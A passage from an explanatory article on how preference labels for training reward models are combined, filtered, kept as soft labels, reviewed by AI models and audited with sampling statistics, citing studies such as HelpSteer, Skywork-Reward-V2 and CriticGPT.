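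About half of that improvement may have come just from dropping doubtful comparisons, since removing those on which labelers felt least confident raised the score to 45.2%. Results for other models and training methods were mixed, though mostly positive. Some labelers had judged so few comparisons that their estimated reliability meant little. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its labelers, so the team treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one labeler.

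Dawid and Skene's method also relies on every item having one true answer. If most labelers like loose verse and a few like rhyme, it will estimate a high error rate for the few who like rhyme. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines this limitation for subjective labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a similar condition for combining labels in general, which is that adding labels brings the result closer to the target only if each label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference.

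### NVIDIA's rule for combining labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule that doesn't estimate anybody's reliability. Three to five labelers independently grade each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and they cannot choose zero. The researchers keep the three grades closest together and drop the comparison if those three span more than two points. Otherwise, they average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

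With grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. They span four points, so the comparison is removed. This test removed 10% of comparisons. In another 22% of those remaining, the grades averaged zero, and the researchers left them out of training. Together the two cuts removed about 30% of comparisons.

The weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades, which include all the labels collected. It rose to 0.843 after the first round of filtering and 0.878 after the second. Both later figures, like the 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, partly reflect the filtering.

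*HelpSteer3-Preference* applied the same rule to a much larger collection, with over 6,400 labelers. Wang and colleagues also dropped a comparison if any labeler thought neither response was valid. They took wide disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that labelers had missed something important. Labelers could search the web but could not use language models. This ban probably helps keep their errors independent, since people who consult the same chatbot will repeat its mistakes.

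Labelers at one vendor may share habits. Scale AI's labelers mostly expressed strong preferences, while those at Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, more often called a response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale's training may have encouraged stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

### What happens to the dissenters

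The majority formula works because every label counts, whichever response it favors. NVIDIA's rule removes labels that disagree with the others, so the three that remain are no longer independent judgments.

Suppose five labelers, each right 80% of the time, split three to two. Under the assumptions of the majority formula, the majority's answer has an 80% chance of being right, the same as a single label. Dropping the two dissenting labels leaves the answer unchanged but makes the comparison look like a unanimous vote of three, which would have a 98% chance of being right. One of the dissenters may also have been the only labeler to check a fact.

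The two-point limit never rejects a comparison with five valid grades, even if the labelers answered at random. Nobody can choose zero, so at least three of the five labelers must favor the same response, and three grades on the same side can't span more than two points. If the grades are −3, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the first three and records that the first response is better, with a strength of −2, although the average of all five is close to zero. Grades of −1, −1 and 1, however, average to zero after rounding, so a mild two-to-one split never reaches the reward model.

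A project can select for agreement without hiding dissent if it judges confidence from the whole panel. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict people's preferences between images. In the main part of the dataset, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the team used the pairs with a confidence above 95%. The project still relied on senior judgment at the start, when candidates had to match at least 16 of 20 answers from a set that professional artists had labeled.

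Huang and colleagues kept more of the contested comparisons but gave them less weight. A unanimous comparison had a training weight of 0.88, while a three-to-two split among equally reliable labelers had a weight of 0.51. The weighting added about a point on Arena-Hard when the team also estimated each labeler's reliability, but without those estimates the model did slightly worse than with equal averaging.

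## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

A ruling or majority vote reduces a comparison to one answer, so a narrow split looks the same as a unanimous choice. Some researchers think this discards useful information, because many disputes reflect real differences in taste, values or how people read the prompt. If three labelers prefer loose verse about a goldfish and two prefer rhyme, these researchers would record the three-to-two split and train on it.

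### What labelers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disputes in MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, and in HelpSteer2, including the ratings that NVIDIA had filtered out. They counted a comparison as disputed if labelers favored different responses and at least one labeler had more than a slight preference. Disputed comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

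They listed ten causes after reading 100 disputes from each dataset. A dispute can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
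| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. The first response described the server's strengths, and the second displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible ways to interpret the request. In another case, labelers had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word response on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

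Errors were a factor in at most a quarter of the disputes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the labelers, and a labeler who skipped half of a long answer would also look like they were disagreeing about length. When three of the researchers sorted the same disputes independently, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

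More direct evidence comes from HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labeled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined posts on which labelers split between hateful and offensive. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These labelers had apparently read the post carefully but disagreed about where offensive speech becomes hateful.

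*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by using statistics to separate the difficulty of each item from each labeler's lasting tendencies. In its case study, the disagreement came largely from stable differences between labelers.

### Training on the split

The simplest way to keep a split is to use a soft label, which is the share of labelers who chose a given response. Let $s$ be the share who chose response A, and let $P$ be the reward model's probability that A wins, calculated from the score gap as before. Training then minimizes

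$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,s \log P + (1-s)\log(1-P)\,\right]$$

After a 5–0 vote, $s$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. After a 3–2 vote, $s$ is 0.6 and the loss is lowest when $P$ is also 0.6, at a gap of 0.41 points. The push on the gap is now the difference between $s$ and $P$. The last column shows this difference for the earlier example, where A leads by two points and $P$ is 0.88.

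| Votes for A and B | Target $s$ | Best gap | Push at a two-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 1.0 | No limit | Widens it, 0.12 |
| 3–2, soft label | 0.6 | 0.41 | Narrows it, 0.28 |
| 3–2, majority label | 1.0 | No limit | Widens it, 0.12 |

Training on all five labels as separate examples gives the same average loss. Even a project that buys one label per comparison keeps some of the disagreement, because different labelers will answer similar comparisons differently and the reward model learns from all of them. Individual labelers can also express doubt through graded answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the loss to these answers, so that "slightly better" can count as a target between 0.5 and 1.

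*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people systematically disagree, the spread of their labels is a far better estimate of the truth than any one vote. The estimate can still be rough, because five labelers drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree one time in 16.

Experiments comparing soft labels with majority labels have had mixed results. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Training on all the toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. However, each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all probably also meant training on more examples.

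On HateXplain, accuracy on disputed posts was about 58% with or without soft labels. On posts where annotators were split between hateful and offensive, soft labels made the model somewhat less confident in its mistakes, at 65% compared with 71% without them. This helps if someone uses the model's confidence to decide which posts need a human check. Accuracy is also a harsh test of soft labels, since it requires a single right answer even where people disagreed.

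### When one score is not enough

A small gap between two scores can mean that nearly everyone finds the responses equally good, or that people feel strongly and are evenly divided. A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot distinguish these cases.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted about as clear a winner on disputed comparisons as on agreed ones. They also tested whether a small gap between the two responses' predicted scores could identify disputed comparisons, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Models trained on every label separately scored 0.44 and 0.49, so keeping all the labels did not solve the problem by itself.

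A model that predicts an average score and a variance for each response worked better. It scored 0.62 and 0.58, and it predicted which response people chose as well as the ordinary models did. It is still a weak detector, and a team that used it to pick comparisons for extra labels would miss many disputes.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain part of the difficulty. In such a model, with mean scores $m$ and variances $v$,

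$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is one point higher. If both variances are 0.5, A wins 84% of the time, but if both are 8, it wins only 60% of the time. The trouble is that doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix the size of the variances, and in their tests the plain version did no better than Bradley–Terry.

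To fix this, they add two rough quality labels to each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With MultiPref as training data and a small Llama model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to between 78% and 82%, depending on who supplied the quality labels. Bradley–Terry scored 72% with soft labels and 76% with majority labels. On HelpSteer3, soft labels scored 79% and majority labels 78%, while the new method scored 80% to 84%.

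The quality labels came from other AI models rather than people, so some of the improvement may reflect information about good answers already present in those models. Marking down high-variance responses led to better choices among several candidates, at least as scored by a separate reward model. When the team trained an assistant against each reward model, the one built on majority labels soon misdirected its training, while the soft-label version was more reliable.

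None of this guarantees that minority tastes affect what users see. If 60% of people prefer loose verse, an assistant trained to earn the highest average score will still write loose verse. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes training several reward models, weighted so that their preferences match the split among labelers. If 60% of labelers prefer one response, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it. Each reward model can then train its own version of the assistant, and the developer can offer users several answers or let them choose a version. This preserves more disagreement but costs more to run.

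### Community Alignment

A dataset can also lose differences in preference before anybody labels it. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer secular advice. If the model generates only secular replies, the labels can't show that anyone wanted a faith-based one.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models covered only 41% of these preferences and leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Sampling four responses from a model in the usual way produced at least one with traditional values only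 15% of the time. That rose to 60% when the team asked the model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. At the start of each conversation, labelers chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary response. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, enough to measure disagreement with some precision. The median labeler made 67 comparisons, so researchers can also study whether one person's choices follow a pattern. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

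Labelers explained 44% of their choices, and auditors checked the explanations. Checking explanations lets a project catch careless work without overruling anyone's taste. A low agreement rate would be a poor reason to reject these labels, because the team chose the responses to bring out disagreement. Labelers in an ordinary project may disagree less, since the responses they compare are more similar.

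### Asking the same person again

Keeping every label also keeps the noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that one-off forced choices can't separate noise from lasting differences, however many people answer. The table shows three groups that would all split evenly between two poems.

| | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | Picks "no preference" if allowed |
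| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's choice wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question shows which labelers hold firm opposing preferences, and offering a "no preference" option shows which ones don't care. Under certain assumptions, the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person changes their answer equals the rate of disagreement due to lasting differences. If two people disagree 30% of the time and individuals change their answers 20% of the time, lasting differences account for 10 percentage points. One assumption is that a labeler's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Labelers who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, which makes the lasting differences look too large.

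*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

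With 75 judgments, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and probably larger because the judgments came from just ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, although the researchers used it as a reason to test their model only on strong ones. Some of the changes may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how noisy a single answer is. Suppose each person has a settled leaning on every comparison, and every answer has the same chance of matching it. Ignoring ties, the formula applied earlier to pairs of OpenAI researchers then gives a match 80% of the time, so one answer in five would go against the person's own leaning. For strong preferences, the same calculation gives about 85%, so a perfect model of people's leanings would match their one-off answers about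 that often. The researchers described their model's 72.8% accuracy as close to the 73.9% repeat rate, but on these assumptions the model had considerably more room to improve than that comparison suggests.

Everyone in the study judged responses to their own questions, so there is no measured rate of disagreement between people. Without one, we can't tell how much of that disagreement is real. The 73% agreement between OpenAI's researchers would be the wrong substitute, because they were comparing summaries under shared instructions.

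Repeating the question also can't show that a consistent answer means what the developer thinks it does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, though clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

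Their more basic objection is that some answers don't express a preference. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This noise doesn't always cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Soft labels would have made these raters' inconsistency look like a more permissive point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters produces a better reward model.

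### Sorting out the mistakes

Critics also object that some disputes have a right answer. If four labelers miss an invented medical claim and one catches it, a soft label gives the false response 80% support. Supporters reply that a project can find such mistakes first and keep only the disagreement that remains.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labeled 500 items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

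In one item, a text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. One person accepted the claim that they can cost as much as $5, apparently misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected that explanation. Such errors appeared in 38% of the items, which the researchers had drawn from a collection already known for disagreement. Removing the errors raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each, so much of the disagreement remained after the people who had disagreed reviewed their own work.

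The same method could work for preferences, since labelers on many projects already write reasons for their choices. It would take a lot of time, though. The first round took each person about 26 hours and the second about 15. It would also miss errors that labelers still can't see after reading the other explanations. The researchers tried a stricter test that kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three people accepted it, and agreement rose to 0.69. But that test lets a majority discard a minority's reading, which is what supporters of keeping disagreement wanted to avoid.

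## The case for AI models as reviewers

People read slowly, so reviewers usually see only a fraction of the labels. Even in CHEEMS, the Chinese project with several checking teams, two of them each verified only 30% of the labels. A language model can read every label, so supporters of AI review would have a model check them all and have people review only the comparisons it is likely to get wrong.

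A model can label everything while people audit and correct its labels, or people can label while a model flags likely errors. Some projects have two models label the same items and ask a person to decide where the labels conflict. These arrangements differ mainly in how they find hard cases, and therefore in which errors they miss.

### A model labels and people correct it

The clearest numbers come from fact-checking, where labels have right answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model at Google DeepMind check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model made up to 50 attempts to research each sentence with a search engine, then gave its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of attempts that reached this verdict. Several people also rated each sentence, and the team took their majority vote.

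| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Majority of people | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where it was unsure. Using their answers for those sentences raised total accuracy to 89.3%. If people had relabeled 280 sentences chosen at random instead, accuracy would have fallen by about a percentage point. The team picked a confidence cutoff that worked well on the same data, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

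The table also shows that the model made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. This method would have missed the other 125, because a person would never have seen the sentences where the model was more confident.

The best division of labor can also change quickly. Showing people the model's evidence without its verdict raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But after more practice, when a typical rater's accuracy had risen from 75% to 83%, the same help made no measurable difference.

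*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to preferences. A language model labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the most common patterns in the labels, so its scores tend to contradict labels that don't fit them. If the language model chose the rhyming goldfish poem but the reward model scores the looser one two points higher, the language model's label is probably wrong.

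The team ranks all pairs by how strongly the reward model supports the existing label. It reverses the lowest-ranked labels without human review and has people relabel the pairs ranked slightly higher. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and the ones that seemed reliable, and repeats the process. On two public datasets, this method matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human labels.

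This works best if the language model's errors are scattered. If it consistently favors longer answers, the reward model will learn the same bias and put those labels near the top of the ranking. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the top pairs, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch major misunderstandings.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined people and models on a much larger scale. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all involving text written by models, and tried to work out which labels to trust.

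Language models labeled each pair in the first stage with the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Fewer than 20 annotators then verified a small share of the pairs, starting with objective and uncontroversial ones. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code. They could consult leading chatbots but had to make the decision themselves. If an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair. In some of these pairs, the user had asked something vague and both responses requested clarification in slightly different words.

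The verified pairs then guided the labeling of others:

1. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs.
2. For each verified pair, it searched the unverified pool for similar ones. It took eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response, but only one if the model had given the right response a 90% probability.
3. For each new pair, it found similar human-verified pairs and put them in the prompt as examples. Several language models judged the new pair repeatedly, and the team combined their votes.
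4. It added the new labels to the training data and started again, for eight rounds in total.

This first stage covered up to a million pairs. People took no part in labeling the rest. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified pairs, and kept a pair if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. The CHEEMS team filtered GPT-4o's labels in a similar way.

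After filtering, 26 million pairs remained. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. Both rates are high for preference data, although most of these pairs were objective.

The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. These labels made up less than half a percent of the final dataset, but the reward models depended heavily on them. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the filtered data averaged 79.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.2 when models filtered the data without human guidance. Adding back pairs with their labels reversed widened the gap, to 83.0 against 74.5.

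A smaller experiment tested what the annotators needed in order to be useful. Each row shows the gain over a starting score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also the models' notes on the pair | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI tools | 3.2 |

People working without help barely improved the reward model. Skywork's results suggest that a ban on language models, like NVIDIA's, can hurt results when the answers are checkable. The models classified about three quarters of Skywork's pairs as objective, so the finding may not extend to subjective tasks such as writing poems.

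It may also be out of date, because models from 2026 might need less human guidance. In a separate one-round test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, and Liu and colleagues suggest that weak judges may be part of the reason. When the team used the full group of language models directly as a judge, including newer ones added late in the project, it averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks. The main Skywork reward model, trained on the 26 million pairs, scored 85.8.

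Discarding ambiguous pairs makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it also removes many of the disputes that supporters of soft labels want to keep. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not fully capture minority preferences.

### People label and a model looks for errors

OpenAI tested this arrangement on its own training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated CriticGPT's criticisms of that code, so the team could judge the criticisms against known bugs.

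The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critic, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

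Reviewers would therefore find about four times as many problems per answer by following the critic as by rereading answers at random. However, the 24% covers only flagged answers, so it doesn't measure what share of all the errors the critic found. Some of the difference may also come from people's tendency to defer to suggestions.

The critic often reported nonexistent or trivial bugs. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so in this study people helped mostly by rejecting bad criticisms.

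McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the improved labels because it would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse. This could happen even if total errors fall, because random errors tend to average out, while a reward model will learn a mistake that a critic makes every time.

### Two models label and a person settles disputes

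*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can verify claims that peer reviewers make about scientific papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 800 such claims as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine, once using the authors' replies to reviewers and once using the paper. The two models disagreed on 40% of the claims in one round and 43% in the other.

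A person then ruled on each disagreement, seeing both labels in random order without the models' names. The person could choose either label or assign a different one. Neither model was right in 8.1% of the disagreements based on replies and 10.3% of those based on papers. A form that asked only which model was right would have forced the person to record a wrong label in about one in ten disagreements.

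When two models choose different responses from a pair, one must have picked the better response, if there is one. The human reviewer would still need a way to record a tie or reject both, since two confident models could otherwise turn a pair with no good answer into a clear preference.

A person who only has to approve a model's label may also accept it too easily. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot-testing tool from Singapore's government technology agency. The tool shows reviewers a model's suggested label and the relevant passages, but requires them to select a label themselves rather than approve or reject the suggestion, which at least makes them consider the options. The pilot had eight testers and did not compare this requirement with simple approval, so its effect is unknown.

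### Errors that models share

The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model whose work it checks. Suppose two models each choose the better response 80% of the time, and a person decides whenever they disagree. The table compares the case where the models' errors are independent with one where each model also makes half of the other's errors.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
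| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64% | 70% |
| Models disagree, person decides | 32% | 20% |
| Both wrong, nobody looks | 4% | 10% |

Shared errors leave the person fewer disputes to settle, which makes the system look cheaper and more reliable. But the share of wrong labels that nobody sees is two and a half times as large.

There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the companies had announced no connection. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when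 they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

A reviewer related to the model being trained is especially worrying because it may approve the flaws that training should remove. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same provider. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were often small but large enough to reorder closely matched models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that a judge's agreement with the model it checks cannot automatically count as independent verification.

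AI reviewers may also agree with one kind of human rater more than another, for example with crowd workers more than with experts. A project that used such a reviewer to flag human errors would send more of the experts' labels back for correction.

### What defenders propose

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that juries of smaller models from different vendors can reduce bias. It also describes using human-labeled examples to set a confidence threshold, below which the judge passes the item on. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that adding judges does not correct a bias they all share. In its tests, AI judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

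A project can also require each judge to qualify. Tan and colleagues let a model vote only if its macro F1 is above 0.5. Macro F1 measures how well the model's labels match human ones, averaged across the options. If no model passes, the tool gives no automatic score. This is a low threshold for a choice between two equally common labels, since random guessing would score about 0.5.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between models to improve labeling rules. Six models applied an early set of rules to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts labeled cases on which the models disagreed strongly and explained their choices, and a language model then rewrote the rules. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with the new rules, compared with 57.8% with rules that the experts had spent six months revising by hand. The new rules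 may simply have been worded in a way that suits language models, and the study did not test whether they would help human labelers.

But if all six models misread a rule in the same way, they wouldn't disagree, so an expert wouldn't be alerted to the mistake. To find such errors, people have to check some labels that no model has flagged. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors against known answers separately for each model it evaluates. In the invented example with two models, a person checking a random sample of the labels both models agreed on would find that one in 17 was wrong if the models' errors were independent, and one in eight if half of the errors were shared.

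## How many labels an audit must check

A random check finds hidden errors only if it covers enough labels. If one label in 17 is wrong, a check of 20 labels finds no errors about 30% of the time. The number of labels needed depends on the purpose of the check. Estimating the error rate, whether to publish it or track it from week to week, usually takes more checks than deciding whether to accept a batch or send it back. The calculations below assume a reviewer who makes no mistakes, although real reviewers miss some errors.

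### Estimating an error rate

Suppose an auditor checks 100 labels from a batch of 1,000 and finds five errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but a different 100 labels might easily have contained three errors or eight. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend reporting an exact confidence interval along with the estimate. If the auditor found $k$ errors, the limits of a 95% interval are the rates $\theta_l$ and $\theta_u$ for which

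$$P(X \ge k;\ \theta_l) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le k;\ \theta_u) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of errors in a random sample of the same size. At the lower limit, a sample with this many errors or more would be unusually bad luck. At the upper limit, a sample with this few or fewer would be unusually good luck. The probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, because the auditor never checks the same label twice.

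At a true error rate of 5%, 100 checks give a margin of about ±4 points and 200 checks give about ±2.75. An auditor who has checked 100 labels therefore can't tell an excellent batch from a rather poor one. Halving the margin takes about four times as many checks. For a large dataset with 5% errors, a margin of ±2 points takes about 450 checks and ±1 point takes over 1,800.

*EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 395 of 400 audited records were correct in a Chinese benchmark of 8,336 recruitment tasks. That is an error rate of 1.25%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.9%, so the full benchmark could contain from about 35 to 240 wrong records. The formula in most introductory textbooks, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, would give 0.2% to 2.3%. Its upper limit is too low, and Klie and colleagues advise against the formula because it works badly near zero, where a good dataset's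 error rate should be. Both calculations treat the 400 records as a simple random sample. The team actually used a stratified sample, drawn separately from different parts of the benchmark, so the right interval also depends on how it divided the 400 checks.

The textbook formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero, but the auditor can easily use the exact calculation instead. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance that $n$ labels are all correct is about $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the auditor must check enough labels to bring this below 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) applies this calculation to systems that shortlist items for a search, and shows how to adjust it when several audits run at once. With ten audits, the threshold for each drops from 5% to 0.5%. The same adjustment would work for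 ten labelers who are each audited separately.

| To show that the error rate is below | Checks with no errors, one audit | Checks per audit, ten audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |

### What projects do in practice

Most published datasets come with no error rate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those that used human annotators, 18% reported an error rate. The rate usually came from a sample, with a median size of 200. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many used a round number or a percentage such as 5%.

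The median error rate in these papers was 6%. If an audit of 200 items from a large dataset finds that rate, the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%, so the result is weak evidence of whether one dataset is cleaner than another. The survey recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

The survey also uses TACRED, a dataset about relations between the people and organizations named in a sentence, to argue for larger samples. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Another team later rechecked every item and found a rate of 23.9%. But the confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 items is only about 4% to 10%, so chance can't explain the gap. The first reviewers must have missed errors or applied a more lenient standard, or else their sample wasn't random. Checking 3,000 items in the same way would probably have narrowed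 the interval without correcting the estimate.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A team that receives a batch every week can decide whether to accept it without knowing its error rate. It can use acceptance sampling, which means checking $n$ labels and accepting the batch if no more than $c$ are wrong. The method comes from manufacturing, and much of its vocabulary dates from the Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. NIST, the US standards agency, stresses in its statistics handbook that the main purpose is to decide on a batch, not to estimate its quality.

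Before choosing $n$ and $c$, the team has to settle four numbers:

- the acceptable error rate, $p_a$
- the unacceptable error rate, $p_r$
- the producer's risk, $\alpha$, which is the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is only $p_a$
- the consumer's risk, $\beta$, which is the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is $p_r$

In labeling, the vendor bears the first risk and the customer bears the second. For batches between the two rates, the team is content with either decision. The plan then has to satisfy

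$$P(X \le c;\ p_a, n) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad P(X \le c;\ p_r, n) \le \beta$$

A computer can find the smallest plan by starting with $c = 0$. It calculates the largest sample that still protects the vendor and the smallest that protects the customer. If the customer's minimum is no larger than the vendor's maximum, the plan uses that minimum. Otherwise, the computer raises $c$ by one and tries again.

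In a strict example from Klie and colleagues, 1% errors are acceptable and 3% are not. For a batch of 1,000 labels, the auditor checks 428 and accepts the batch if at most eight are wrong. This plan rejects a batch with 1% errors less than 1% of the time and accepts one with 3% errors about 5% of the time. (Their list of settings gives the risk of accepting a bad batch as 10%, but their strict plans hold it to 5%.) If the limits are 2% and 5% instead, checking 245 labels and allowing eight errors keeps the risk of rejecting a good batch below about 5% and the risk of accepting a bad one below about 10%.

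Even the more relaxed plan checks a quarter of the batch. Acceptance sampling takes less work than a precise estimate, but detecting a small difference in quality still requires many checks.

### Checking in stages

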